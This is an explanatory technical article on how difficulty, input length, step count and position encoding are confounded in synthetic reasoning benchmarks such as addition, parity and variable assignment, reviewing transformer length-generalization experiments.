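# Separating difficulty from sequence length and position in synthetic reasoning tasks

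## Why harder synthetic problems are usually longer ones

Easy-to-hard generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to solve problems harder than those in its training data. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of a model that trains on three-step planning problems and is then given five-step ones. Researchers often study this ability with synthetic reasoning tasks, such as sums, mazes and logic puzzles, which a program generates at a chosen difficulty. Length generalization is the related ability to solve longer instances of a task than those in the training data. The two are easy to confuse because a harder synthetic problem is nearly always longer too. Length is then a confound, meaning that it changes along with difficulty, so either could explain the result.

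Interest in this question comes largely from the problem of supervising AI. People can label easy problems reliably but label the hardest ones badly or not at all, so a developer may have to train a model on easy problems and hope that the skill carries over. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5. They restricted human supervision to levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as the hard tasks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with school and college questions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. More recently, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider handing AI safety research to AI agents, including work on which human judgement is systematically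 flawed. Developers who train on easier substitutes cannot grade the hard task directly, so they must predict how the training will generalize, and the quality of that prediction depends on how well they can explain past successes and failures.

Early results on natural questions were encouraging, but later ones were less so. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data alone usually gave a model 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions of six datasets into ten difficulty bins based on how thousands of language models had done on them. They trained on one bin at a time and found that the gains shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of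 Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets with several obstacles, including features that a model might learn instead of the truth. No technique they tried performed reliably well.

Part of the disagreement is over what "hard" means. Hase and colleagues included question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps among their measures of hardness. For the models that Kordi and colleagues examined, the number of steps had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and of −0.08 on MATH. In a synthetic task the experimenter sets the difficulty exactly, which seems to avoid the disagreement, but changing that setting also changes other properties of the problem, usually including its length.

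### Tokens, positions and steps

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, units that may be single characters or chunks of several. Its central mechanism, attention, computes a representation of each token as a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Attention by itself takes little account of order, so most transformers have a position encoding, the part that tells the model where each token stands or how far apart two tokens are. The common choices are these:

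- A learned absolute encoding gives every position its own vector, which training adjusts. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, uses this kind.
- A relative encoding makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them.
- A rotary encoding turns the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position, so that their match depends on distance. The models in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) have it.
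- Some models have none, and must recover order from the fact that each token can draw only on earlier ones. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, chose this for the small models they trained from scratch.

We can now distinguish four quantities. Input length is the number of tokens in the problem as the model reads it. A test problem has positional novelty if it contains token positions, or distances between tokens, that never occurred in training. Step count is the number of operations that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Algorithmic difficulty is what a solving procedure requires apart from the number of steps, such as search, branching or a particular kind of memory. For example, finding a ten-move route through a maze is algorithmically harder than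 following the same route when it is already marked.

### One sum, counted token by token

Lee and colleagues, for example, write addition with one token per character. The sum of two n-digit numbers has up to n+1 digits, and *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) writes all n+1 by convention. With the plus and equals signs, the string has 3n+3 tokens. Adding two three-digit numbers takes 12 tokens, with eight for the problem and four for the answer. Adding two six-digit numbers takes 21, with 14 for the problem and seven for the answer.

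Suppose a model trains only on three-digit sums and then fails on six-digit ones. Several differences between the two tasks could each explain the failure. Positions 13 to 21 are new, and a learned absolute encoding has no trained vectors for them. With a relative or rotary encoding, the distances between tokens also matter. Digits in the same column are now seven tokens apart instead of four. Training included distances of seven, but never between two digits that had to be added, and it included no distances from 12 to 20. The answer is also three tokens longer, so there are more chances for error, and the sum can involve six carries instead of at most three.

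Holding the length at six digits removes most of them. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i, counted from the right, and let cᵢ be the carry coming in. The answer digit is (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, and the carry going out is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. So a column whose two digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. The carry going out depends on the carry coming in only when the two digits add up to exactly 9.

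| Sum (21 tokens each) | Carries | Longest chain of carries in which each depends on the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 111111+222222=0333333 | 0 | 0 |
| 999999+999999=1999998 | 6 | 1 |
| 999999+000001=1000000 | 6 | 6 |

The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows. The middle row shows that the number of carries is a poor stand-in for step count, since every column there adds up to 18 and so produces a carry without needing one from the previous column. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) includes a "hard carry" test of this type, such as 999+999=1998, which has many carries but few steps by the count above. Small transformers trained on random three-digit sums stayed generally accurate on it.

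Random sampling rarely produces sums like the one in the bottom row. If all digits are equally likely, about 2.3% of six-digit sums have six carries, but only about one in 220,000 has a carry that starts in the units column and passes through five columns whose digits sum to 9. The equivalent chain occurs in about one in 220 three-digit sums. Each extra digit makes the longest possible chain one step longer and ten times rarer, so high accuracy on random long sums is almost no evidence of accuracy on long chains.

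The sum with the longest chain of carries is also not necessarily the hardest for a given model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, a language model with public training data, on sums of two, four and six digits with controlled carries. Accuracy fell from at least 97.7% at two digits to between 60.4% and 72.8% at six. Yet sums in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest group, at 96.8% to 100%, while sums with digit patterns that merely suggest carries were the hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%.

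Familiarity is one likely reason. Dalton searched about 2.6 million records of the model's public post-training data for the test equations and found exactly one of the four-digit ones, 9999+1=10000. The near-perfect score may also rest on very few different sums. Only 98 of the 128 test equations at each length were distinct, and random six-digit sums almost never coincide, so the repeats must be in the specially constructed groups. Pairs such as 111111+222222 and 999999+000001 help explain carry chains but are a poor test of a language model.

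### Generators with a single difficulty setting

An experimenter can choose the digits in an addition problem, but many problem generators tie difficulty to length by design. Lee and colleagues, for example, define the difficulty of an addition problem as the length of its longer operand. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) sorts the difficulty settings of 12 benchmarks into categories. The context-length category includes the sequence length in a bracket-matching task and the number of blanks in a number puzzle.

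Reasoning Core, a suite of generators for planning, logic, equations and other formal tasks, clearly couples difficulty with length. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) control each generator with one continuous number, a "difficulty knob", which adjusts factors such as proof depth, number of variables and plan length. Where a factor must be a whole number, the generator rounds up or down at random, so a setting between two and three variables produces some problems with two and some with three. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025), who first described the suite, list proof depth as a factor for logic, the number of variables for equations and plan length for planning. A higher planning setting therefore requires more actions, which makes the answer longer because it lists one action per line. In the task of simplifying algebraic expressions, the number of variables, the range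 of the numbers and the depth of nesting all increase together.

Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 200 problems per task at level 0 and another 200 at level 5. It failed more often at level 5 on most tasks, which shows that raising the level makes problems harder, but not whether GPT-5 failed because of depth, the number of things to track, or length. A training experiment would have the same ambiguity. Their pre-training mixture draws 80% of its examples from level 0 and the rest from levels 1 and 2, so a model trained on it would face unfamiliar values of several of these quantities at once on a level-5 test. This is a problem when someone treats a curve of accuracy against level as a measurement of reasoning, but it is not a fault in a suite meant to supply training data of graded difficulty.

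*Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in small simulated worlds, has the same property. Its four difficulty labels jointly scale the size of the grid, the number of objects or constraints, the amount of randomness and the length of the task. Mean success across four agents fell from 54.8% on "easy" to 17.3% on "expert", and again the fall cannot be attributed to any single factor. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, generates logic puzzles with separate controls for length, intrinsic difficulty and the share of distractors, meaning material in the input that does not affect the correct answer. Without such separation, the factors always rise together, and no later statistical analysis can determine how much each one contributed.

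### Four controls

The most direct way to test whether more reasoning steps alone make a model fail is to fix the input length and vary the number of steps, as in six-digit sums with short and long carry chains. If accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, neither input length nor new input positions can be the reason. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a procedure, because small error rates compound over many steps. At a constant per-step accuracy (the probability of carrying out a step correctly, given that the earlier steps were correct) of 99%, a model completes six steps 94% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time. In many tasks, a shorter computation inside an input of fixed size also leaves more of that input as distractors. And if the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, more steps make the output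 longer and so introduce new output positions.

The opposite design fixes the number of steps and varies the length. Written as 000123+000456=0000579, a three-digit sum fills all 21 tokens but needs no more carrying than before. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) pads operands with zeros like this to keep the number of digits fixed. If a model solves 123+456 but fails on the padded version, its problem is with length, position or padding, not arithmetic. The experiment cannot separate these three causes, because padding adds new positions and distractors along with the extra tokens. Success on the padded version is evidence only about length and does not show whether the model could manage a longer chain of steps.

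A trainer can remove positional novelty on its own by exposing the model to the new positions during training while keeping the problems easy. For example, the 12-token sum might start anywhere from position 1 to position 10, so that the model trains on every position up to 21. If the model then solves six-digit sums, its earlier failure was positional. If it still fails, the cause is less clear, because no two tokens in a shifted short sum are more than 11 apart and the digits of a column are still four apart. Training on zero-padded sums supplies the right distances as well, but it also teaches the model that the left-hand columns always hold zeros. Researchers have also tried to fix the position encodings themselves, with mixed success.

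Training on longer problems is a cruder form of exposure, and it changes more than position. Lee and colleagues took a model that had learned reversed addition, with the units digit first, on numbers of up to 16 digits. They had it answer slightly longer sums, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process one digit at a time until it was nearly perfect at 100 digits. No human labelled anything beyond 16 digits, so the method succeeds on the supervision problem. But in each round the model had already practised on sums only one digit shorter, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model trained only on sums of up to 16 digits could go straight to 100.

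The remaining control keeps the length fixed and changes the kind of task. *Extrapolation by Association* includes two tasks that could be compared this way, one that adds digits column by column and ignores carries, and another that only marks where the carries fall. Gomezjurado Gonzalez ran a fuller version of this comparison, with transformers that read a whole number n in some number base and write the next term of its Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n+1 if it is odd. The largest inputs have five digits in both base 12 and base 16. To reach 90% accuracy on numbers outside the training set, the model needed about 1,700 training numbers in base 12 and about 5,500 in base 16.

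Carries explain the difference well. Tripling a digit in base 12 gives a multiple of 3, and an incoming carry of at most 2 can never raise it to the next multiple of 12, so each outgoing carry depends on one digit alone. In base 16, the digit 5 triples to 15, which produces an outgoing carry only if there is an incoming one. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted the ordering of the bases before training. Base 6 is further evidence against length as the explanation, because its inputs are longer than those of base 8, yet it needed about 400 training numbers and base 8 needed about 6,000.

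This is good evidence that length alone does not determine how much data a task requires, but it has two limits as evidence about easy-to-hard generalization. First, the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the test was in-distribution (inside the range of problems used in training) and did not measure out-of-distribution performance. Second, changing the task usually changes more than one thing. Base 16 has more digit symbols to learn than base 12, and it also allows carries to run through several columns, which raises the step count. To attribute a failure to algorithmic difficulty, an experimenter would have to match the two tasks in their number of steps as well as their length.

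## Parity and variable assignment with input length held fixed

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues at Google (2022) applied several of these controls to the same two tasks. They started with LaMDA, a family of Google language models already trained on ordinary text, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on short problems and tested them on longer ones.

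The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The string 0 1 1 0 1 contains three, so its parity is odd, written as 1. Someone reading from left to right needs to remember only the parity so far, which flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0.

In variable assignment, the input is a short Python program whose lines set variables to True or False. The model must give the value of the variable named in the last line. For example:

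```
a = True
b = False
b = not b
a = a and b
print(a)
```

The third line makes b True, so a stays True and the answer is True. Anil and colleagues generated "chain-like" programs, in which nearly every line affects the answer, and "diverse" programs, which have more variables and more types of operation and can include lines that don't affect the answer.

### Larger models failed in the same way

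The basic experiment used four models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For parity, the models trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits (the paper's appendix gives 3 to 20), and the test strings had up to 40. For variable assignment, the training programs were chain-like and had 3 to 8 operations, and the test programs had up to 19. All the models were nearly perfect within the training range and got rapidly worse beyond it. The largest model did hardly better than the smallest.

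Anil and colleagues also trained models on programs with shuffled lines, which no line-by-line method could solve. On programs longer than those in training, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs. The remaining accuracy of both groups on these longer programs probably came from surface statistics, such as which operators a program contains, rather than from running the program.

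*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) still cites Anil and colleagues for the view that model size and the number of training examples often do not decide whether a model generalizes to longer inputs. But runs with the same architecture, the same data and nearly the same loss within the training range had very different accuracy on longer strings, depending on the learning rate and batch size, so a single failed run is weak evidence about what transformers in general can learn.

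### Thirty bits with an unfamiliar number of ones

In the parity task, a 40-bit string has more tokens than a 20-bit one, uses new positions and usually contains more ones. To isolate the effect of the number of ones, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits, then trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and about chance outside it. Memorization cannot explain the accuracy within that range, because about a billion 30-bit strings have 10 to 20 ones and the training set had only a million examples. The failure outside it cannot be due to input length or new positions, since all strings had the same length and used the same positions.

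Anil and colleagues suggest that the number of ones is a more relevant measure of length for transformers. However, a growing number of state changes cannot fully explain the difficulty, because their models also failed on strings with fewer than 10 ones, which have fewer state changes than any string in training. The number of steps, in the ordinary sense, did not increase either. A left-to-right procedure takes 30 steps on a 30-bit string however many of the bits are ones, since it has to check each bit to know whether to flip.

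Fixing the length replaced one confound with another, because a string with 25 ones has a length within the training distribution but a number of ones outside it. The basic experiment already had this confound. A random 21-bit string has 17 or more ones about 0.4% of the time, and a random 40-bit string about 87% of the time. A model that can only handle counts it has seen would fail on most long strings even if it had no trouble with length itself.

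An unfamiliar number of ones is enough to make these models fail, but length might also hurt performance independently. Anil and colleagues do not report a test of this, which would use 40-bit strings whose number of ones was common in the training strings.

### The counting shortcut

A transformer has an easy way to compute the parity of a 30-bit string in one parallel pass instead of 30 left-to-right steps. If attention gives every position equal weight, the result is the average of the bits, which is the number of ones divided by 30. Later layers then only have to turn that number into "odd" or "even".

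The conversion is the weak step because the right answer alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises, and the ordinary layers of a transformer have no built-in way to continue an alternating pattern. They have to learn the answer separately for each count from 10 to 20, and nothing in the training data determines what they output for 21. Variable lengths make the conversion harder. Ten ones in 20 bits and 15 ones in 30 bits both average one half, but 10 is even and 15 is odd, so a conversion learned at one length is wrong at another.

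The errors in the 30-bit experiment fit this account. Outside the training range, accuracy alternated between 0% and nearly 100% as the number of ones increased by one. The models tended to answer 1 when a string had many more ones than zeros, and 0 when it had many more zeros. Since a constant answer is right for every second count, average accuracy was near chance. A model that followed the left-to-right procedure with occasional errors would not produce this pattern.

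In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found similar behaviour in small transformers trained from scratch. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol, and parity needs only two states. They proved that a transformer can reproduce any such machine with far fewer layers than the sequence has steps, which they call a shortcut. They then trained transformers on random 100-bit strings, about half of whose bits are ones. Accuracy fell as the share of ones in the test strings moved away from one half, and the models failed on counts they had not seen. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, remained perfectly accurate. The counting explanation predicts these results, though they are indirect evidence about what the transformers compute internally.

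Newer results suggest that counting is not what makes parity hard. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers trained on majority tasks stayed above 96% accuracy in a test on longer strings, while those trained on parity tasks did not. Majority also depends on the number of ones, but the model has to learn only one threshold, "at least half", which is the same at every length.

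### Padding and shifted positions

A scratchpad should discourage the counting shortcut because it requires the model to write the running parity after every bit. For the input 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, Anil and colleagues used the scratchpad 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, whose last digit is the answer. Models fine-tuned on these scratchpads still failed on longer strings.

One possible cause was the position encoding. To write the fifth running parity, the model needs the fourth one and the fifth input bit, which is about 20 tokens back in a 20-bit string and about 40 tokens back in a 40-bit string. LaMDA's relative encoding has a learned value for each range of distances, so on a long string the right bit may be at a distance whose value was never adjusted in training.

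To remove this difference, Anil and colleagues added dummy tokens to the left and right of both the string and the scratchpad. The eight-bit example above becomes – – – 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 – –, and its scratchpad gets the same padding. Every problem then had the same number of tokens, and every running parity was the same distance from its input bit. They randomly varied how many dummy tokens went on each side. Padding helped, but the models still had significant trouble with longer strings.

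Even with this control, some of the remaining failure could be positional. Short training strings came with many dummy tokens and the longest test strings with few, so a window nearly full of real bits was new to the model. Encodings of this type also group large distances into ranges, so the right bit may share its learned value with the bits next to it. Padding keeps the right bit in a familiar range but does not keep other bits out of that range.

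Liu and colleagues tried a different remedy on parity and a bracket-matching task. They randomly shifted the positions during training so that the model saw every position that occurs in the longer test sequences. Accuracy on longer sequences improved but was still not perfect. As with the shifted sums discussed earlier, shifting leaves the longest distances between tokens untrained. But Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the position encoding altogether, which leaves no unfamiliar positions or distances to encode. Unfamiliar positions and distances therefore seem to be only part of the problem with parity. Longer random strings also contain more ones, whatever position encoding is used.

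### Knowing when to stop

Another possible cause of failure on long problems was the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its output. Models trained on short outputs tend to produce it too early, so they can fail even when they could have continued correctly. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated the ability to continue from the ability to stop at the right point. They trained each network both with and without end tokens, let both versions write past the correct length, and then cut off the output at the best point.

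One of their tasks was SCAN, which turns commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. They tested several limits on the length of the training sequences. The table gives the share of longer sequences that each network got exactly right.

| Network and training limit | Normal scoring | End token blocked in testing | No end token in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
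| Transformer, 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |

The transformers' apparent failure was mostly a failure to stop at the right place. For the LSTM with a limit of 22 actions, blocking the end token during testing barely helped, but leaving it out of training more than tripled accuracy. Training on end tokens had therefore also changed what the LSTM learned about the content. Newman and colleagues found that LSTMs trained with end tokens on a bracket task sorted their internal states by position, which stopped working beyond the training lengths.

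SCAN's standard limit of 22 has its own confound, because about 80% of the test problems use a command pattern that never occurs in training. Newman and colleagues therefore added higher limits. The benefit of leaving out the end token did not clearly extend to natural language, since it made no consistent difference in German-to-English translation.

Errors in when the model stops cannot explain the main parity results of Anil and colleagues. Without a scratchpad, the answer was a single bit, so the model could not stop partway through it. With the padded scratchpad, the output always had the same length, so it ended at the same position as in training.

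### Errors in the first steps

When the input was longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps of their scratchpads. Writing the fifth running parity takes the same computation in a 15-bit string as in a 35-bit one, so these mistakes cannot come from errors compounding over many steps. Only the rest of the input differs, so Anil and colleagues attributed the mistakes to distractors, which here are the bits and earlier running parities that the current step does not need.

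To test this, they trained four models on padded scratchpads. One saw every token, one had the irrelevant input bits hidden, one had the irrelevant scratchpad tokens hidden, and one had both hidden. The model with both hidden generalized perfectly to longer strings. Distractors in the input hurt performance more than those in the scratchpad.

The models' success with all irrelevant tokens hidden is good evidence that they could carry out the individual steps, but weaker evidence about why they had failed to find the right bit. Hiding those tokens leaves only one input bit and one running parity, so the models no longer have to search. They could therefore succeed whether the original problem was distraction by similar tokens or a position encoding too coarse to single one out.

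Experiments with labelled steps suggest that the difficulty is in finding the right step. Anil and colleagues also rephrased parity as a story about people flipping a coin, in which every line has a number and a name. They gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few short worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, and it did far better on longer problems, up to 20 flips. The comparison changes several things at once, one of which is that the model can find the right line by its label instead of its position.

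Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) have since built a theory around labels of this kind in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They found that transformers trained from scratch on ordinary scratchpads still do not generalize to longer problems in parity and two harder tasks. Performance improved when they marked places in the input with unique "signpost" tokens or changed what the scratchpad records.

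They also describe a parity scratchpad that needs no search. For 1101, which has three ones, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping once it has written one more word than there are ones. The last word, "odd", is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare the number of words written with the number of ones, which transformers can do at unfamiliar lengths much more reliably than they can look up the right bit.

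### Longer programs with familiar dependency depth

Variable assignment allowed a control that parity did not. A program's dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of operations leading to the variable in its last line. In the terms used here, it is the program's step count. Two programs can have the same number of lines and very different depths:

| Program | Lines | Dependent operations in the longest chain |
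|---|---|---|
| `a = True; b = False; c = True; d = False; a = not a; print(a)` | 6 | 1 |
| `a = True; b = not a; c = not b; d = not c; a = not d; print(a)` | 6 | 4 |

Anil and colleagues trained a 255-million-parameter model on diverse programs with up to about 16 lines. They then tested it on programs with 20 operations, more than any in training, and grouped these programs by depth. At each depth, the model was about as accurate as it was on programs of familiar length. During training, it also learned shallow programs before deeper ones. Depth therefore predicted difficulty much better than the number of lines did.

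This test paired a longer input with a familiar computation, which the parity experiments did not do, and the model passed it. However, the longest training programs had 15 operations according to the appendix, so the test programs were only a third longer, whereas the parity strings roughly doubled in length.

The experiment also does not show how the model would handle unfamiliar depth at a familiar length. Its failure on the chain-like programs suggests that it would do badly, but length and depth increased together in those programs, which also used fewer variables and fewer types of operation. Depth is therefore a plausible cause of that failure, but the evidence is indirect.

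Extra lines did little harm here, whereas extra bits did a lot in parity. This is probably because the bits in a parity string all look alike, while a line of code names the variable it changes, so a model can ignore a line about c when the question is about a.

A variable's name is not enough to identify its current value, since a program can set the same variable several times and only the latest value matters. Kraus and colleagues got better answers from language models by adding comments that record each change of value. If a variable starts as False and the comments record three changes to True and two back to False, it must now be True. The model can compute this by comparing the counts, without finding the most recent change.

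### Transformers that cannot fit parity in training

All these parity experiments assume that the model has learned the short problems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, a comparison of seven theories of what transformers can do, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that this assumption can fail. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on the parity of eight-bit strings, using 65,536 training examples, and accuracy on the training data was only 49.7% to 59.1% across five runs. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each model saw each string about 2,000 times during training and could have succeeded by memorizing the answers.

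*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity, so the difficulty is probably not in what a transformer can represent. Altabaa and colleagues attribute it to optimization, the process by which training searches for good weights. Parity is unusually hard to learn gradually because flipping any single bit changes the answer. A model that correctly uses seven bits out of eight does no better than chance, so training gets almost no signal that it is making progress. Solutions also seem to be rare. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with randomly chosen weights almost surely fails to compute parity once the inputs are long enough.

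This does not contradict the earlier successes in fitting parity with transformers. Altabaa and colleagues, and Anil and colleagues in their 30-bit experiment, labelled only the final answer. But Altabaa and colleagues trained for 2,048 steps, while Anil and colleagues started from pretrained models and trained on parity for about 20,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues labelled each bit with the parity of the string up to that point, which gives a model easy cases to start from, since the parity of one bit is the bit itself. The best of their 20 four-layer models was essentially perfect on 100-bit strings, but the median accuracy was 80.9%. Writing out the steps helps in a similar way. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers quickly learned parity when three quarters of the training examples included the steps.

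Parity experiments still provide weaker evidence about length than they once seemed to. If a model has not learned the short strings, its failure on long ones is not evidence about length, so experimenters have to report accuracy within the training range first. The 30-bit experiment avoids this problem because its models were perfect within their training range. But when success on short strings depends this much on the labels, the amount of training and luck, a failure on longer strings may reflect which solution a particular run happened to find. The large effect of the learning rate and batch size in the 2022 experiments is consistent with this explanation.

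Generalizing from parity to other tasks is also risky. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 8 to 32 bits to determine whether at least half the bits were ones, and the best configurations remained accurate at 256 bits. The parity test strings were just as long and random, and differed only in the question. Longer inputs and new positions are therefore not enough on their own to make a transformer fail, at least with a suitable position encoding.

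Parity is not a fixed limit for current language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five models on 128-bit parity, and none could solve it reliably without intermediate reasoning, but GPT-5 could with reasoning switched on. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many long parity problems GPT-5 saw in training, so its success is not evidence that it generalized from short strings to long ones.

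## Adding and copying longer strings under different position encodings

The majority task showed that new positions do not always make a transformer fail. How much they hurt performance depends on the position encoding. Researchers can measure the encoding's effect by keeping the task the same and changing only the encoding. Addition and copying suit this test because the computation at each step is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right digit or token.

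### Why untrained positions fail

A transformer with a learned absolute encoding is almost certain to fail at positions beyond its training range. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, explain this with a task that consists only of finding a position. The model reads 8 to 16 random tokens and outputs the one that stands a fixed number of places before the last. The model adds each position's vector to the vector of the token standing there. The vector for position 17 then has the following history:

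1. Training changes each number in the model according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if that number changed slightly.
2. No training input has a 17th token, so the model never uses the vector for position 17. Changing this vector could not change the error, and its gradient is exactly zero throughout training.
3. The vector keeps the random value it started with. If training includes weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers a little at every step, the vector drifts towards zero instead.
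4. In both cases it holds no information about the task. On a longer input the model still attends to some position inside the trained range, which is the right one only by chance.

Accuracy was 100% at trained lengths and about 7% at longer ones, where guessing would give 5%. Stretching or rescaling the trained position vectors to cover longer inputs left accuracy at chance.

A rotary encoding avoids the problem because the positional part of the match between two tokens depends only on their distance, so a rule such as "look three tokens back" works the same way at 48 tokens as at 16. A two-layer rotary model that had to look three tokens back was still 100% accurate at 48 tokens, but a one-layer model that had to find the token just before the last fell to 83%.

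Singh and colleagues instead attribute this gradual loss to the fact that attention weights must add up to one, so every extra token slightly reduces the correct token's share. If the other tokens each get, on average, a fraction r of the correct token's weight, the correct token's share among L tokens is 1/(1 + (L − 1)r). With the values they fitted for attending to the token three positions back, the share falls from about 87% at 16 tokens to 69% at 48. This drop comes from input length itself and would remain even if every position were familiar.

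### Randomized positions

The obvious remedy is to train on the later positions. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) gave short training inputs random positions between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order. A five-token input might get positions 12, 340, 341, 1,007 and 1,950. The tokens keep their order, and over many inputs training covers the whole range of positions.

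They trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 tokens, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points on average, comparing the best randomized encoding on each task with the best ordinary alternative. The average hides very different results. Guessing gets 50% on each of these six tasks:

| Task | Best without randomization | Best with randomization |
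|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a repeated string | 56.5% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate a string | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Add two binary numbers | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 52.2% | 52.1% |

Unfamiliar positions clearly caused most of the difficulty in the first two tasks but hardly any in parity, which makes sense because the order of the bits doesn't affect the answer. Addition and duplication fall in between. Each figure is the best of 30 runs (ten seeds at three learning rates), so these results overstate typical performance.

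The addition result is hard to interpret. The models wrote all the answer digits at once, so they had to resolve any chain of carries in a single pass. They also had to work out which digits belong in the same column, and randomized positions don't make that easier, because the distance between those digits varies even among sums of the same length.

*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) represents positions with fractions instead of whole numbers. In training, each token gets a random value between 0 and 1, again in increasing order. In testing, the values are evenly spaced over the same range, so they are closer together in longer inputs. On copying, a model with this method was about 80% accurate at twice the training length. Its accuracy still fell as inputs grew, although all the position values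 stayed within the training range.

### Leaving the encoding out

Another approach is to omit position encoding. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared this with four common encodings on ten tasks, including copying and addition. In most tasks, the models trained on lengths up to 20 and were tested on lengths up to 40. Models with no encoding ranked best overall. The next best were models with the relative encoding from Google's T5 language model. This encoding gives all distances beyond a threshold the same learned value.

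A causal model without a position encoding can still work out each token's position. If the token at position t spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the marker at the start of the input gets 1/t of the attention, and later layers can work out t from that. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer can recover absolute positions and that later layers can then compute distances between tokens. So leaving out the encoding doesn't necessarily remove positional novelty. In this construction, an attention share of 1/40 is new to a model that has only seen inputs of up to 20 tokens.

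The advantage of using no position encoding does not hold in general. In Shimizu and colleagues' copying experiment, models without one were only about 20% accurate at 1.5 times the training length. On addition, several specialized encodings have since done much better than no encoding.

Rotary encodings did poorly in the 2023 comparison but succeeded in Singh and colleagues' task, probably because the correct token in that task was the same distance away at every length. In copying and addition, the distance grows with the input.

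### Matching digits by place value

To write one digit of a sum, a model needs the two digits in the same column and the incoming carry. Suppose we write every number with its units digit first, so that 123+456=579 becomes 321+654=975. Each answer digit is then four tokens after the matching digit in the second number and eight after the one in the first. In a six-digit sum these distances are seven and fourteen, so a model that has learned to attend four and eight tokens back will add the wrong digits.

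Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that models trained on sums of up to ten digits often added together digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit sums.

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) removed the changing distances by padding every number to a fixed width. Models trained on up to five digits with a relative encoding could then add much longer numbers, with accuracy declining gradually up to nearly 50 digits. Accuracy dropped abruptly at 50 digits, which filled the whole width and left none of the padding that had always separated the numbers in training. With an absolute encoding, accuracy collapsed at six digits.

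They also tested whether training on the missing positions would make the absolute encoding work on longer sums. They added the same number of zeros to the right of both numbers, turning 12+34 into 12000+34000, so that real digits appeared in every position. The model was more than 99.9% accurate on these shifted sums but still failed on longer ones. In ten-digit sums, most of its errors were in the units column, which looks easiest. Every training sum that extended past the fifth column had zeros as its units digits, and the model had apparently learned that connection.

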